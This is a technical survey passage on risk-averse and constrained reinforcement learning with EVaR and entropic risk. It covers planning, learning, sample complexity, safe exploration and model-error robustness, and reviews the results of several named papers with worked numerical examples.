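An agent that remembers its path can choose whichever of reward and utility it has not yet received, so both equal exactly 1 in every run. An agent without memory that chooses the reward with probability p has an expected reward of 0.5 + p and an expected utility of 1.5 − p. Matching the first agent's reward requires p to be at least 0.5, which leaves an expected utility of at most 1. The utility also varies from run to run, so its entropic value is below 1 and the agent breaks the limit. Averaging the first agent's policy over its memory gives p = 0.5, which therefore breaks the limit too.

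### Learning under an entropic-risk constraint

Ghosh and Moharrami study an agent that does not know the transition probabilities and learns over K episodes of H steps each. They limit the entropic risk at a fixed β rather than EVaR. The usual primal-dual method for constrained MDPs, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting λ, has two difficulties in this setting.

The first problem is that no single Bellman equation covers both reward and risk. With an expected-cost limit, the agent can treat r − λc, the reward minus a weighted cost, as a single reward. With an EVaR constraint, future reward enters as an ordinary average but future risk enters as the logarithm of an exponential average, so the two can't be combined into one number per state.

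The second is that strong duality may fail, meaning that the best value of the Lagrangian problem may differ from that of the constrained problem. Standard proofs use strong duality to bound λ, and they need that bound to limit violations. The logarithm causes this possible gap. A direct limit on E[exp(βC)] allows the same policies and leaves no gap when the model is known, as the linear program shows.

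Ghosh and Moharrami overcome the first difficulty with a formula that, in terms of costs, reads

ERM_β(C) = min over z of [ z + (E[exp(β(C − z))] − 1)/β ].

This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with an exponential in place of the excess over z. They follow *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2024), which uses the same technique without constraints. The agent adds to its state a budget that starts at z and falls by the cost of each step. This budget carries the same information as m. To address the second difficulty, they cap λ at K^(1/4).

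In each episode, the algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, computes the best policy for the current λ, chooses the starting budget, and then updates λ. It rounds budgets to a grid with spacing K^(−1/2). With S states and A actions, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the bounds that hold with high probability are

regret: (M + √(H⁴S²A)) K^(3/4),

violation: M √(H³S²A) K^(3/4), where M = (exp(βH) − 1)/β.

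Regret is the total reward lost over K episodes compared with the best acceptable policy, and violation is the total shortfall in the constraint. The average of each per episode shrinks in proportion to K^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many episodes. For expected-cost limits, the totals grow with √K, so halving the averages takes four times as many.

The factor M makes the bounds useless for a strict EVaR limit. Suppose each step costs at most 1 and the limit is a tenth of the highest possible total, H/10. At α = 5%, β must then be at least 30/H, so exp(βH) is at least about ten trillion. A better proof might not remove M, since Ghosh and Moharrami report that a regret bound containing M is known to be tight for learning with an entropic objective and no constraint. The violation bound also sums shortfalls and surpluses across episodes, so an overly cautious policy in one episode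 can cancel an unsafe one in another. Ghosh and Moharrami leave a bound without this cancellation to future work.

They tested the algorithm on a 5 × 5 grid for 15,000 episodes, with smaller bonuses than the theory requires. The table gives averages for the last 20 policies. Higher utility is again better, and the limit is a minimum.

| β | Minimum entropic utility | Achieved | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
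| 0.01 | 2.2 | 2.76 | 1.95 |
| 0.0001 | 2.2 | 2.20 | 2.80 |
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 2.80 | 1.90 |
| 0.0001 | 2.6 | 2.57 | 2.24 |
| 0.01 | 2.9 | 2.78 | 1.92 |
| 0.0001 | 2.9 | 2.80 | 1.88 |

Three of the six settings ended below the minimum, one of them only slightly. Greater caution can't be the main reason for the lower reward at β = 0.01, although Ghosh and Moharrami attribute it to that. Total utility on their grid lies between 0.7 and 3.2, so by Hoeffding's lemma the entropic value at β = 0.01 is within 0.01 of the plain average. The two values of β therefore impose nearly the same constraint, and most of the difference in reward must come from the learning process. The experiment shows that the algorithm runs, but it hardly tests risk aversion.

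### Nested EVaR constraints

The other approach applies EVaR again at every step, which restores a Bellman equation. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, minimise the nested risk J(π) of one cost c while keeping the nested risk D(π) of a second cost, here called f, at or below d. The one-step measure can be any coherent one. Their Lagrangian is

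L(π, λ) = J(π) + λ (D(π) − d).

They relax this to a problem that works state by state. Let ρ be the one-step risk measure, such as EVaR. The planner looks for the values V and the multiplier λ that

maximise V(s₀) − λd

subject to V(s) ≤ c(s, a) + λf(s, a) + γρ(V(s′)) for every state s and action a.

For expected cost, this is a linear program and its optimal value is exact. For other coherent measures, it gives only a lower bound on the lowest achievable J, because it chooses λ before the policy instead of after it and because it merges the two costs before measuring their risk. By subadditivity, the risk of a sum can be lower than the sum of the risks. A lower bound does not assure safety, because the true risk may be higher. The resulting policy always takes the same action in a given state and is not guaranteed to meet the limit.

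The constraints are differences of convex functions, but they are not convex because the convex function ρ(V) is on the larger side of the inequality. The solver finds a local optimum by replacing ρ(V) with a linear approximation around its current guess, solving the resulting convex problem, and repeating from the new solution.

The CVaR and EVaR programs contain an error as printed. Each measure is a minimum over a variable, z for CVaR and β for EVaR, and Ahmadi and colleagues optimize that variable together with V. This would be correct if the minimum were on the smaller side of the inequality. Because it is on the larger side, the inequality must hold for every z or β, but the programs require it to hold for only one, so V can be made arbitrarily large. For example, a process with one state, a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.95 has a total discounted cost of 20, but V = 900 satisfies the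 printed CVaR condition with z = 1,000. The published values are therefore not proven lower bounds. For a given λ, a planner can avoid this error by iterating the nested Bellman equation and computing ρ exactly at every state.

### The rover experiment

Ahmadi and colleagues tested their method on a simulated rover that crosses a grid towards a goal. Obstacles cover a quarter of the grid, hitting one incurs a cost of 10, and every move uses 2 units of fuel. The rover minimises the risk from obstacles under a limit on fuel, with α = 15%. In the test runs, 3, 6 or 9 single-cell obstacles, depending on the grid, each had a 20% chance of having moved to a neighbouring cell. The table shows the share of 100 runs that ended in a collision.

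| Measure | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid | 20 × 20 grid | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 9% | 18% | 21% | 0.7 to 1.6 s |
| Nested CVaR | 1% | 3% | 5% | 5.4 to 10.5 s |
| Nested EVaR | 0% | 0% | 2% | 3.2 to 6.6 s |

EVaR and CVaR both clearly reduced collisions. EVaR's advantage over CVaR is less certain (2 collisions compared with 9 in 300 runs), and some advantage is expected because EVaR is stricter at the same α. Ahmadi and colleagues do not report how much longer the safer routes were.

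The experiment provides almost no evidence about constraints. The fuel limits were 50, 10 and 200 for the three grids. At γ = 0.95, a rover that kept moving forever would use only 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40 units of discounted fuel, so the limits of 50 and 200 could never bind. The limit of 10, on the middle grid, covers five moves.

*Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) extends the nested approach to agents that cannot see the full state. These agents follow a controller with a small fixed memory, and for EVaR, each step in improving the controller is a convex optimization problem.

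### What a nested limit implies for a whole run

According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a nested EVaR limit can be read as allowing an adversary to change the transition probabilities at every state and action by a KL divergence of up to ln(1/α). Static EVaR allows that amount only once, on average over the whole run. Under the nested limit, the changes can total up to T ln(1/α) over T steps, so without discounting, nested EVaR at level α is at most static EVaR at level αᵀ. With 20 steps and α = 15%, αᵀ is about 3 in 10¹⁷, so a nested limit can be extremely cautious.

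As with CVaR, satisfying a nested EVaR limit still does not guarantee satisfying the static one. Suppose a run has two stages, each with a 40% chance of an accident that costs 100 and ends the run. At α = 50%, the second stage has an EVaR of 94.9, and the whole run has a nested EVaR of 99.7. The robot would satisfy a nested limit of 99.8, but its cost would exceed 99.8 in 64% of runs. A static limit of 99.8 would allow this in at most 50% of runs.

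Two weaker guarantees do hold for a nested limit of d. The expected cost is at most d, because EVaR is never below the mean at any step. The total can also exceed d only if the outcome of at least one step exceeds that step's EVaR. This has a probability of at most α each time, so

P(C > d) ≤ 1 − (1 − α)ᵀ.

At α = 5%, this bound is 64% for 20 steps and 99.4% for 100 steps. To get a useful guarantee for the whole run from it, an operator has to choose α per step, as with a failure budget.

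Strong duality can fail here too. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with an uncertain transition probability in which the Lagrangian and constrained problems have different values unless the uncertainty is zero.

### Is there a complete method for the static constraint?

No paper published by early October 2026 appears to combine a limit on the EVaR of total cost with a search over β and a guarantee for the resulting policy. In September 2026, the survey of related work in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) still cited Ghosh and Moharrami for entropic-risk constraints, and they use a fixed β. In other recent work, Tangri and Calliess constrain VaR, and Gao and colleagues constrain a fitted quantile. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes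 and Stochastic Optimal Control* covers static risk measures, but only as objectives.

*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* proves that its Lagrangian problem is exact, under a condition on the constraints, but it measures the risk of individual steps instead of the risk of a run. Suppose the delivery robot's run has 100 steps and each delay or crash takes up one of them. The worst 5% of steps have an average cost of 0.38, or 38 when scaled to a run, while the CVaR of the run's total cost is 28. For costs, keeping the scaled figure within a limit also keeps the run's risk within it, but this is stricter than limiting the run's risk directly. The method covers CVaR and ERM, but EVaR needs the additional minimisation over β.

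An operator with a fixed β can obtain a valid EVaR guarantee from an ERM method by tightening the limit. If ERM_β(C) is at most d − ln(1/α)/β, then EVaR is at most d. With d = 30, α = 5% and β = 0.2, the ERM limit is 15.0. A poor choice of β lowers reward, but the guarantee still holds. Repeating this over the grid of β values would give a complete planner for small problems with a known model, when combined with the linear program of Kumar and colleagues and a policy that keeps the extra variable.

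## Can an EVaR policy be learned from experience?

An agent can learn a policy with a low EVaR from sampled runs, and proofs show that the learning converges for small problems. The main obstacle is that EVaR depends on E[exp(βC)], and rare, very high-cost runs dominate this average. For the delivery robot at α = 5%, the best β is 0.0586. At that value, the 1% of runs with a crash account for 77% of the average.

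### Estimating EVaR from a sample of runs

The obvious way to estimate EVaR is to apply its formula to the observed runs as if they were the whole distribution. Ahmadipour and Garivier prove that the EVaR of a bounded outcome always lies within the outcome's range, so this estimate can never exceed the highest cost in the sample. If each run has a 1% chance of a crash, a sample of 50 runs has about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of containing no crash, and the estimated EVaR is then at most 10.

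| Crashes in 50 runs | Probability | Estimated EVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.5% | usually 10 |
| 1 | 30.6% | about 87 |
| 2 | 7.6% | about 97 |
| 3 or more | 1.4% | 100 |

The true EVaR is 77.0, but the average estimate is about 41, and no sample of this size gives an estimate close to the true value. Sample estimates generally tend to understate the risk because EVaR is concave in the distribution, as Ahmadipour and Garivier note. By Jensen's inequality, the average estimate therefore cannot exceed the true value.

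Ahmadipour and Garivier also prove that EVaR is continuous for bounded outcomes, so the estimate approaches the true EVaR as the observed distribution approaches the true one. The result gives no rate of convergence. For the delivery robot, the standard error of the EVaR estimate falls to about 1.7 after 5,800 runs. Reaching the same standard error for CVaR takes about 11,000 runs, because CVaR is more sensitive than EVaR to the crash probability. So once a sample contains dozens of crashes, the EVaR estimate is not unusually noisy.

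The main problem is that a sample may contain no crashes. The robot incurs a cost of 14,000 in one run in 10,000, so a log of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no crash. From such a log, the estimates of CVaR and EVaR are both zero, although the true values are 28 and about 5,600.

This makes a strict EVaR limit very hard to verify by testing. To meet a limit of 30 at α = 5%, the delivery robot's crash probability must be at most about four in a million, compared with 1.1% under the same limit on CVaR. If testing produces no crashes, it takes about 270 runs to be 95% confident that the robot meets the CVaR limit and about 760,000 for the EVaR limit.

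### Q-learning with an exponential loss

One way to learn an EVaR policy is to estimate the transition probabilities from data and then plan as if the estimates were correct. Ni and Lai did this, but they planned with their incorrect decomposition, so more data cannot remove the resulting error. The ERM-based planners described earlier would be a sounder choice.

Q-learning needs no model. It stores a number q(s, a) for every state and action, an estimate of the lowest expected cost from that point onwards. After a step with cost c that leads to state s′, the agent calculates the error

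z = c + min over a′ of q(s′, a′) − q(s, a)

and changes q(s, a) by ηz, where η is a step size. The estimate settles where positive and negative errors cancel, which is at the average.

Su, Hau and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this method to undiscounted ERM and EVaR. For costs, their update is

q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + η (exp(βz) − 1).

The estimate settles where the average of exp(βz) is 1, and it then equals the ERM. Each update is a step of gradient descent on the loss (exp(βz) − 1)/β − z. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if it minimises an average loss. ERM is elicitable, so the agent can learn it one observation at a time without storing the whole cost distribution.

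Suppose a delivery run is a single step, β is 0.05, and the estimate has reached the correct ERM of 18.6. A run without an incident lowers it by 0.61η, a delay lowers it by 0.35η, and a crash raises it by 57.6η. The estimate therefore drifts down slowly and jumps up whenever the robot crashes.

These jumps restrict the step size η. To keep one crash from pushing the estimate too far, η should be at most 1/(β exp(βz)), where z is the largest possible error. If z can reach 100, the limit is 0.13 at β = 0.05 but only 0.00045 at β = 0.1. Each update can lower the estimate by at most η, so at β = 0.1 an estimate that is 10 too high needs about 22,000 updates to recover.

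The loss depends only on the difference between the target and the estimate, whereas fitting exp(βC) directly would produce numbers too large for a computer to store. *Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning with Itakura-Saito Loss* (Udovichenko, Croissant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a numerically stable loss for the same family of exponential objectives. It uses the Itakura–Saito divergence, which for two positive numbers p and q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. With p = exp(βX) for a target X and q = exp(βy) for an estimate y, the divergence is β times the loss above.

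### What convergence requires

Su and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the optimal ERM values with probability one under three conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Every error z must stay within limits chosen in advance.

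The last condition replaces discounting. In discounted Q-learning, the factor γ shrinks errors at each step, which keeps the estimates bounded. Without it, the proof can use only a weaker property: raising all the estimates by some amount raises the targets by no more than that amount. This property doesn't rule out estimates that grow forever, and at a large β they should, because the true ERM can be infinite. So if z leaves its limits, the algorithm treats ERM as infinite at that β.

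An engineer has to guess the limits. If they are too narrow, the algorithm may reject a usable β, perhaps after the first crash. If they are too wide, the algorithm takes a long time to detect that ERM is infinite.

For EVaR, the agent keeps a separate table of estimates for each β in a grid, spaced as in the planning algorithm. Each observed step updates every table, so a finer grid takes more computation but no more experience. At the end, the agent chooses among the learned policies in the same way as the planning algorithm.

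The smallest β in the grid is harder for a learner to choose than for a planner, which can compare ERM with the expected cost. Su and colleagues doubt that a learner can find a guaranteed starting point without a model. They estimate the lowest and highest possible totals and set β₀ = 8δ/(range)², where δ is the tolerance. An unseen crash can also make β₀ too large. With δ = 1, the delivery robot's range of 100 gives β₀ = 0.0008. If the range is estimated from runs without a crash, it is 10, so β₀ is 0.08 and the whole grid lies above the best value of 0.0586.

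Su and colleagues tested the algorithm on the gambler's game and on a grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping off a cliff. At α = 20%, the learned EVaR matched the exact answer from the linear program after about 20,000 samples in both tasks. On the cliff task, results across six random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.015, small compared with the reward of 2 for reaching the goal.

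Neither task is a hard test of estimation, because bad luck is common in both. The gambler loses 32% of bets, and the agent near the cliff moves in an unintended direction 9% of the time. The convergence proof also does not show how fast the algorithm converges, and it covers only tabular methods, not neural networks. Su and colleagues argue that the gradient update would work with any differentiable approximation, but they did not test this.

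### Policy gradients, and EVaR for agents that seek risk

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. To lower EVaR, it would make the actions in each run less likely in proportion to exp(βC), and adjust β at the same time. A single crash would then dominate the update from a batch of 100 delivery runs, and in a batch without a crash, the agent would learn only to avoid delays.

*Risk-Seeking Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Timescale EVaR Optimization*, by Ganguly, Joseph and colleagues (2025), develops a similar method with the opposite aim. The agent maximises the EVaR of its reward, so it concentrates on its luckiest runs. Suppose it can choose between a guaranteed reward of 5 and a 10% chance of 10, with nothing otherwise. At α = 5%, the gamble has an average reward of only 1 but an upper-tail EVaR of 10, so the agent prefers it.

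Like the CVaR method of Chow and colleagues, the algorithm updates several quantities at different speeds, which is why its title includes "multi-timescale". Ganguly and colleagues analyse its long-run behaviour and report higher cumulative rewards than competing methods on discrete and continuous benchmarks. These results support EVaR as a way to encourage exploration of high rewards, but they are not evidence that it prevents accidents. An engineer who wants caution has to minimise the EVaR of cost instead.

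Cautious versions also exist. *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Divergence Risk* (2025) uses φ-divergences, a family of measures of how much two distributions differ, which includes KL divergence. It proves that a multi-timescale algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. Ni (2025) proposes a policy-gradient algorithm for EVaR.

### How many samples does recursive ERM need?

Convergence proofs do not establish how much experience is enough. Sample-complexity bounds do, but the most developed ones in this area are for recursive ERM, the nested ERM that a planner minimises if it holds β constant in the discounted equation. Unlike static EVaR, recursive ERM has no tail level α and no search over β, and its value does not describe the cost of the whole run. A policy that is nearly optimal for recursive ERM may therefore have a poor EVaR over the whole run.

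In *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) defend the recursive form by arguing that a limit on whole-run risk can still let an agent enter high-risk states. They accept that caution at every step may be excessive in some applications.

Their analysis assumes a generative model, a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. The algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state and action, estimates the transition probabilities from the observed frequencies, and plans in the estimated model. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that the same algorithm needs far fewer samples than the first analysis implied.

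The table gives the number of samples for estimating the optimal values to within ε, with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1 per step. It leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Objective | Samples that suffice | Samples needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) | SA / (ε²(1 − γ)³) |
| Recursive ERM, Mortensen and Talebi | SA exp(2β/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | SA exp(β/(1 − γ)) / (ε²β²) |
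| Recursive ERM, Bahrami and colleagues | SA exp(β/(1 − γ)) / (ε²(1 − γ)²β²) | as above |

1/(1 − γ) is the highest possible discounted total and also the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of steps that matter. At γ = 0.9 and β = 1, the exponential factor in the improved bound is exp(10), or about 22,000, compared with exp(20), or about 485 million, in the first analysis. At γ = 0.99 and the same β, even the improved bound contains exp(100), a 44-digit number.

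In the worst case, an exponential factor in the number of samples is unavoidable because the learner must detect rare disasters. A disaster with cost 1/(1 − γ) has exponential weight exp(β/(1 − γ)), so it can affect the ERM even if its probability is as low as exp(−β/(1 − γ)). The learner needs about exp(β/(1 − γ)) samples to find out whether such a disaster exists.

The improved upper bound and the lower bound differ by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², or 100 at γ = 0.9. The upper bound for finding a good policy, rather than good value estimates, is larger by a factor of S or 1/(1 − γ)², whichever is smaller. The bounds grow without limit as β approaches 0, even though the problem then becomes one of maximizing ordinary expected reward, so they are informative only when β/(1 − γ) is not small.

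### Learning from recorded runs

Many learners cannot choose which actions to sample. In the offline setting, the agent has only a fixed set of steps recorded under another policy. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, analyse an algorithm that estimates a model from the records and subtracts a penalty from the reward of any action with too little data. This pessimism keeps the agent from choosing an action only because a few lucky records make it look good.

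Write x for β/(1 − γ). Their lower bound on the number of records is proportional to

S C* (exp(x) + exp(−x) − 2) / ((1 − γ) β² ε²).

The coefficient C* measures how well the data cover the optimal policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all pairs of state and action, between the pair's frequency under the optimal policy, capped at 1/S, and its frequency in the data, where S is the number of states. Suppose there are 10 states and the optimal policy spends 10% of its time crawling through a doorway, but only 0.1% of the records show a robot doing so. C* is then at least 100, and the worst-case requirement is at least 100 times what it would be if C* were 1.

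Unlike the simulator bounds, this one stays finite as β approaches 0, where it becomes S C*/((1 − γ)³ε²), the known rate for expected reward. For small ε, the upper bound is larger by a factor of 1/(d(1 − γ)), where d is the share of time the optimal policy spends in its least visited state. If that share is 0.1% and γ is 0.9, the factor is 10,000. Bahrami and colleagues have thus settled how the data requirement depends on ε, C* and the exponential of the horizon, but the amount of data a particular robot needs is still very uncertain.

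### Finding the option with the lowest EVaR

The clearest guarantees for EVaR itself are for multi-armed bandits, which have no states. A learner repeatedly chooses one of K options, called arms, and observes a random cost each time. Ahmadipour and Garivier study best-arm identification, in which the learner decides which arm to sample next and when to stop, and must then name the arm with the lowest EVaR, with a probability of error of at most δ.

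Any such learner needs at least

ln(1/(4δ)) / T

samples on average, where T measures how much evidence each sample provides. To be confident, the learner has to rule out every alternative in which a different option is best. Each sample contributes evidence equal to the KL divergence between the true distribution and the alternative one. T is the evidence per sample against the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the learner divides its samples among the options in the best way.

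For example, the delivery robot's fast route has a crash in 1% of runs and its slow route has none, but the learner does not know this. The hardest alternative to rule out is that both routes have the same crash probability, between 0 and 1%. If the learner uses the fast route in a share t of its runs, the evidence per run against this alternative is approximately 0.01 × t ln(1/t). This is highest at t = 37%, so the best learner spends most of its runs on the slow route to check that it is safe.

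For δ = 5%, the bound is then about 440 runs. About 160 of these use the fast route, and they include 1.6 crashes on average. Restricting the fast route to 5% of runs would reduce the expected number of crashes to about 0.5 but raise the bound to about 1,070 runs.

Ahmadipour and Garivier's algorithm uses the Track-and-Stop scheme. It treats the distributions observed so far as the true ones, computes the best division of samples, and samples accordingly until the evidence is strong enough. For outcomes between 0 and 1, they prove that its average number of samples matches the lower bound as δ approaches 0. The computation is demanding because distributions with an EVaR below a given level do not form a convex set.

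An engineer could in principle apply this to an MDP by treating each policy as one option. But an MDP with 10 states and 3 actions has 59,049 stationary policies that pick one action per state, and the learner would have to test them as if it could learn nothing about one policy from running another.

### Damage while the agent learns

These guarantees all apply to the finished policy and don't limit the damage the agent does while it learns. Learning can even require damage. The convergence proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent repeatedly tries every action in every state, including the actions that cause crashes. Estimating the delivery robot's EVaR with a standard error of 1.7 takes about 5,800 runs, and about 58 of those end in a crash.

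Even an algorithm with a tail constraint may not apply it at first. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) tested WCSAC, the method with a CVaR limit, on tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Its first 50,000 steps there were random, so the safety critic had no influence on them.

Most benchmarks report only the average cost of the trained policy. Some also report the cost rate, the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps. A lower cost rate means fewer unsafe steps, but it does not show how they were distributed. Eckel and colleagues give the example of an agent that should approach the centre of a circle without entering a forbidden zone. One path goes deep into the zone for 8 steps in a row. Another touches its edge several times, for at most 3 steps at a time. The total costs are similar, but they regard the first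 path as more harmful and also less useful, because the agent learns where the boundary is from data collected at the edge.

They therefore propose a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). Each episode's score is the length of its longest unbroken run of unsafe steps divided by the length of the episode. EMCC is the highest score in each batch of episodes, averaged over the batches. In a 50-step episode, a longest run of 8 unsafe steps gives a score of 0.16, and a longest run of 3 gives 0.06.

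Eckel and colleagues calculate EMCC separately for each third of training, because most exploration happens early and a safe final phase could otherwise hide a dangerous start. They can also average only the worst share of batches, which applies CVaR to the training process.

The experiments compared five algorithms on the circle task at four levels of difficulty, with three random seeds each. At the second level, only SAC-LB, which replaces the Lagrange multiplier with a penalty that rises near the cost limit, reached the best safe region without exceeding the limit. At the two hardest levels, no algorithm reached that region safely.

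EMCC suits harm that builds up over time, such as overheating or driving above a speed limit. It is a poor measure for the delivery robot because a crash that ends a 100-step run counts as one unsafe step and scores 0.01, less than brushing against a wall for two steps. An operator who fears crashes should count them, weight them by severity, and limit the total over all of training.

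## What if the model of the environment is wrong?

An EVaR limit also protects against some errors in the model. By the dual formula given earlier, EVaR is the highest expected cost under any distribution within a KL divergence of ln(1/α) from the modelled one. If the real distribution is within that distance, the real expected cost is at most the EVaR the planner computed. For the delivery robot at α = 5%, the expected cost is at most 77.0 in every such environment.

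This is a very generous allowance for model error. An operator who chooses a tail level of 5% out of caution about bad luck is also covered for a building where the robot crashes in three runs out of four. If the true crash probability is 5% instead of 1%, and the other outcomes become less likely in proportion, the divergence is only 0.041, compared with a budget of 3.0, and the expected cost is 5.9. An operator who wanted to cover this error and nothing larger could set α to about 96%.

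The protection applies only to the expected cost. The operator needs a larger budget to limit the tail in the real environment as well. If no outcome is more than k times as likely in reality as in the model, the real EVaR at level α is at most the modelled EVaR at level α/k, because the model error adds at most ln k to the divergence. For example, suppose crashes are twice as likely as modelled, at 2%, and delays are still at 9%. The real EVaR at 5% is then 86.7, which is 1.5 below the bound of 88.2 given by the modelled EVaR at 2.5%.

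### Robust MDPs and where the budget applies

A robust MDP replaces the known transition probabilities with an uncertainty set, a collection of probabilities that the planner considers plausible. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest expected cost under the worst member of the set. This is easiest if the set is rectangular, which here means that an adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action separately. The Bellman equation is then

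V(s) = min over a of [ c(s, a) + γ max over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) V(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) contains the plausible distributions of the next state. An optimal policy can be stationary.

Nested EVaR is a robust MDP of this kind. Its uncertainty set 𝒫(s, a) is a KL ball, which contains every distribution whose KL divergence from P(· | s, a) is at most the ball's radius, ln(1/α).

Static EVaR applies the dual formula once, to the distribution of whole runs. To express this in terms of transition probabilities, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* uses the chain rule for KL divergence:

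KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E_Q[ KL( Q(· | hₜ) ‖ P(· | sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

where hₜ is the history up to step t. The adversary has to keep this whole sum within ln(1/α), and its choices can depend on everything that has happened so far. CVaR has the same two versions, with a limit on likelihood ratios instead of divergence.

| Measure | Limit on the adversary |
|---|---|
| Nested EVaR | KL divergence of at most ln(1/α) at every state and action |
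| Static EVaR | KL divergence of at most ln(1/α) in total, averaged over runs |
| Nested CVaR | no next state more than 1/α times as likely as in the model |
| Static CVaR | no complete run more than 1/α times as likely as in the model |

The difference matters when the same error recurs throughout a run. Suppose the robot slips with probability 0.1% per step in the model but 0.5% in reality. Each step then adds 0.0041 to the divergence. Over 100 steps the total is 0.41, well within the static budget of 3.0, but over 1,000 steps it is 4.1, which exceeds the budget. Static EVaR at 5% is then no longer guaranteed to bound the real expected cost of the 1,000-step run.

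A nested budget resets at every step, so it covers the error however long the run is. But at α = 5%, it also lets the adversary raise the chance of slipping from 0.1% to about 53% at every step. An α of 99.6% per step would be enough to cover the actual error. An engineer who uses nested EVaR against model error should therefore choose the radius based on the likely size of the error at one step, not on a tail level meant for whole runs.

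*Robust Markov Decision Processes* states that uncertainty sets with constraints across states and periods usually lead to difficult optimisation problems. It derives the equivalence only for evaluating a fixed policy. Static EVaR is an exception to the usual difficulty because its constraint is a sum over steps and the search over β reduces it to a series of ERM problems.

A different compromise is to assume that the transition probabilities deviate from the model at most K times in a run. The planner then adds the number of deviations so far to the state. This works only if the agent can observe each deviation, but a robot that skids usually cannot tell whether the floor was more slippery than modelled or it was unlucky.

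### RASR: one risk measure for chance and model error

Every model inside a KL ball counts equally. An engineer with data can instead use Bayesian inference to obtain a posterior, a probability distribution over models. *RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022), short for "risk-averse soft-robust", combines randomness in the environment and uncertainty about the model in one objective. "Soft-robust" methods weight models by their probability instead of considering only the worst.

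In RASR, the environment draws new transition probabilities from the posterior at every step and then draws the next state from them. The planner minimises the ERM or EVaR of the total discounted cost over both draws. For ERM, the tower property makes this the same as applying ERM first to the randomness in the transitions and then to the uncertainty about the model.

The two draws at each step are equivalent to a single draw from the posterior's average model. The earlier dynamic program for discounted ERM therefore still applies, with the average model in place of a known one. For EVaR, the planner again searches over β, so computing an optimal policy is no harder than if the model were known.

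The simplification depends on drawing a new model at every step, but model errors rarely change from step to step. Suppose that a run has 100 steps and that the floor is equally likely to be dry, in which case the robot never slips, or waxed, in which case it slips on 2% of steps. If the floor type were drawn anew at every step, the robot would slip five or more times in 0.34% of runs. If it stays the same for the whole run, the figure is 2.5%, about seven times as high. RASR uses only the average slip rate of 1%, so it plans for the lower figure. Hau and colleagues assume a new model at every step because it makes optimisation easier, and they leave fixed but unknown models to future work.

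The RASR paper compares its method with seven others on three small problems. The table shows the EVaR of total reward at α = 1%, so higher values are better.

| Method | River-swim | Population | Inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RASR with EVaR | 50 | −7,020 | 294 |
| ERM with the same β at every step | 50 | −8,291 | 290 |
| ERM over models, average over chance (Erik) | 45 | −8,628 | 290 |
| VaR over models, average over chance (RSVF) | 45 | −8,874 | 257 |
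| VaR over models, average over chance (BCR) | 34 | −8,731 | 281 |
| CVaR over models, average over chance (SRVI) | 34 | −8,714 | 280 |
| CVaR over chance, with the tail level in the state | 23 | −7,238 | 290 |
| Average over both (Derman) | 7 | −7,259 | 287 |

RASR was the only method that did well on all three problems. In river-swim, even the small uncertainty about the model has a large effect on the return, and the risk-neutral method scored only 7. The population problem has large model uncertainty with little effect on the return, and the four methods that were risk-averse only about the model did much worse because of their protection against it.

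RASR came first partly because it optimises the measure in the table and the test environments redraw the model at every step, as RASR assumes. It also outperformed the other methods when Hau and colleagues scored them by VaR and CVaR, where the test design favoured it less. None of these tests measures how RASR performs when the model has the same error throughout a run.

### Risk measures for model error alone

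Four of the methods in the table average over chance and apply risk aversion only to uncertainty about the model. Benyamine and colleagues study this objective in general and ask which risk measures allow planning one step at a time on the original states. They consider monotone, law-invariant measures and require the Bellman equation to hold in every problem where the uncertain probabilities at different states are independent and the set of possible models is convex.

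If the environment redraws the model at every step, the only risk measures that qualify are the worst case, the best case and the expectation. If the model is unknown but fixed, the expectation no longer qualifies. The best case is optimistic, so a cautious planner is then left with the worst case, which makes the problem a robust MDP.

EVaR, CVaR, VaR and ERM are all excluded. ERM is the measure that works for chance, but an average over chance multiplies the value of each next state by the probability of reaching it. A suitable measure must therefore scale in proportion to costs, and ERM does not. EVaR does, but the proof also requires the risks of independent costs to add up exactly, and the EVaR of a sum of independent costs is usually lower than the sum of their EVaRs.

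A small example from Benyamine and colleagues shows that planning with an average model can get even the expectation wrong when the true model is unknown but fixed. A process earns 1 per step and continues with an unknown probability X, drawn once from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5, its expected discounted total is 2 ln 2, or about 1.386. A step-by-step planner that uses the average continuation probability of 0.5 gets 1.333, which is too low because a process that has survived several steps probably has a high X.

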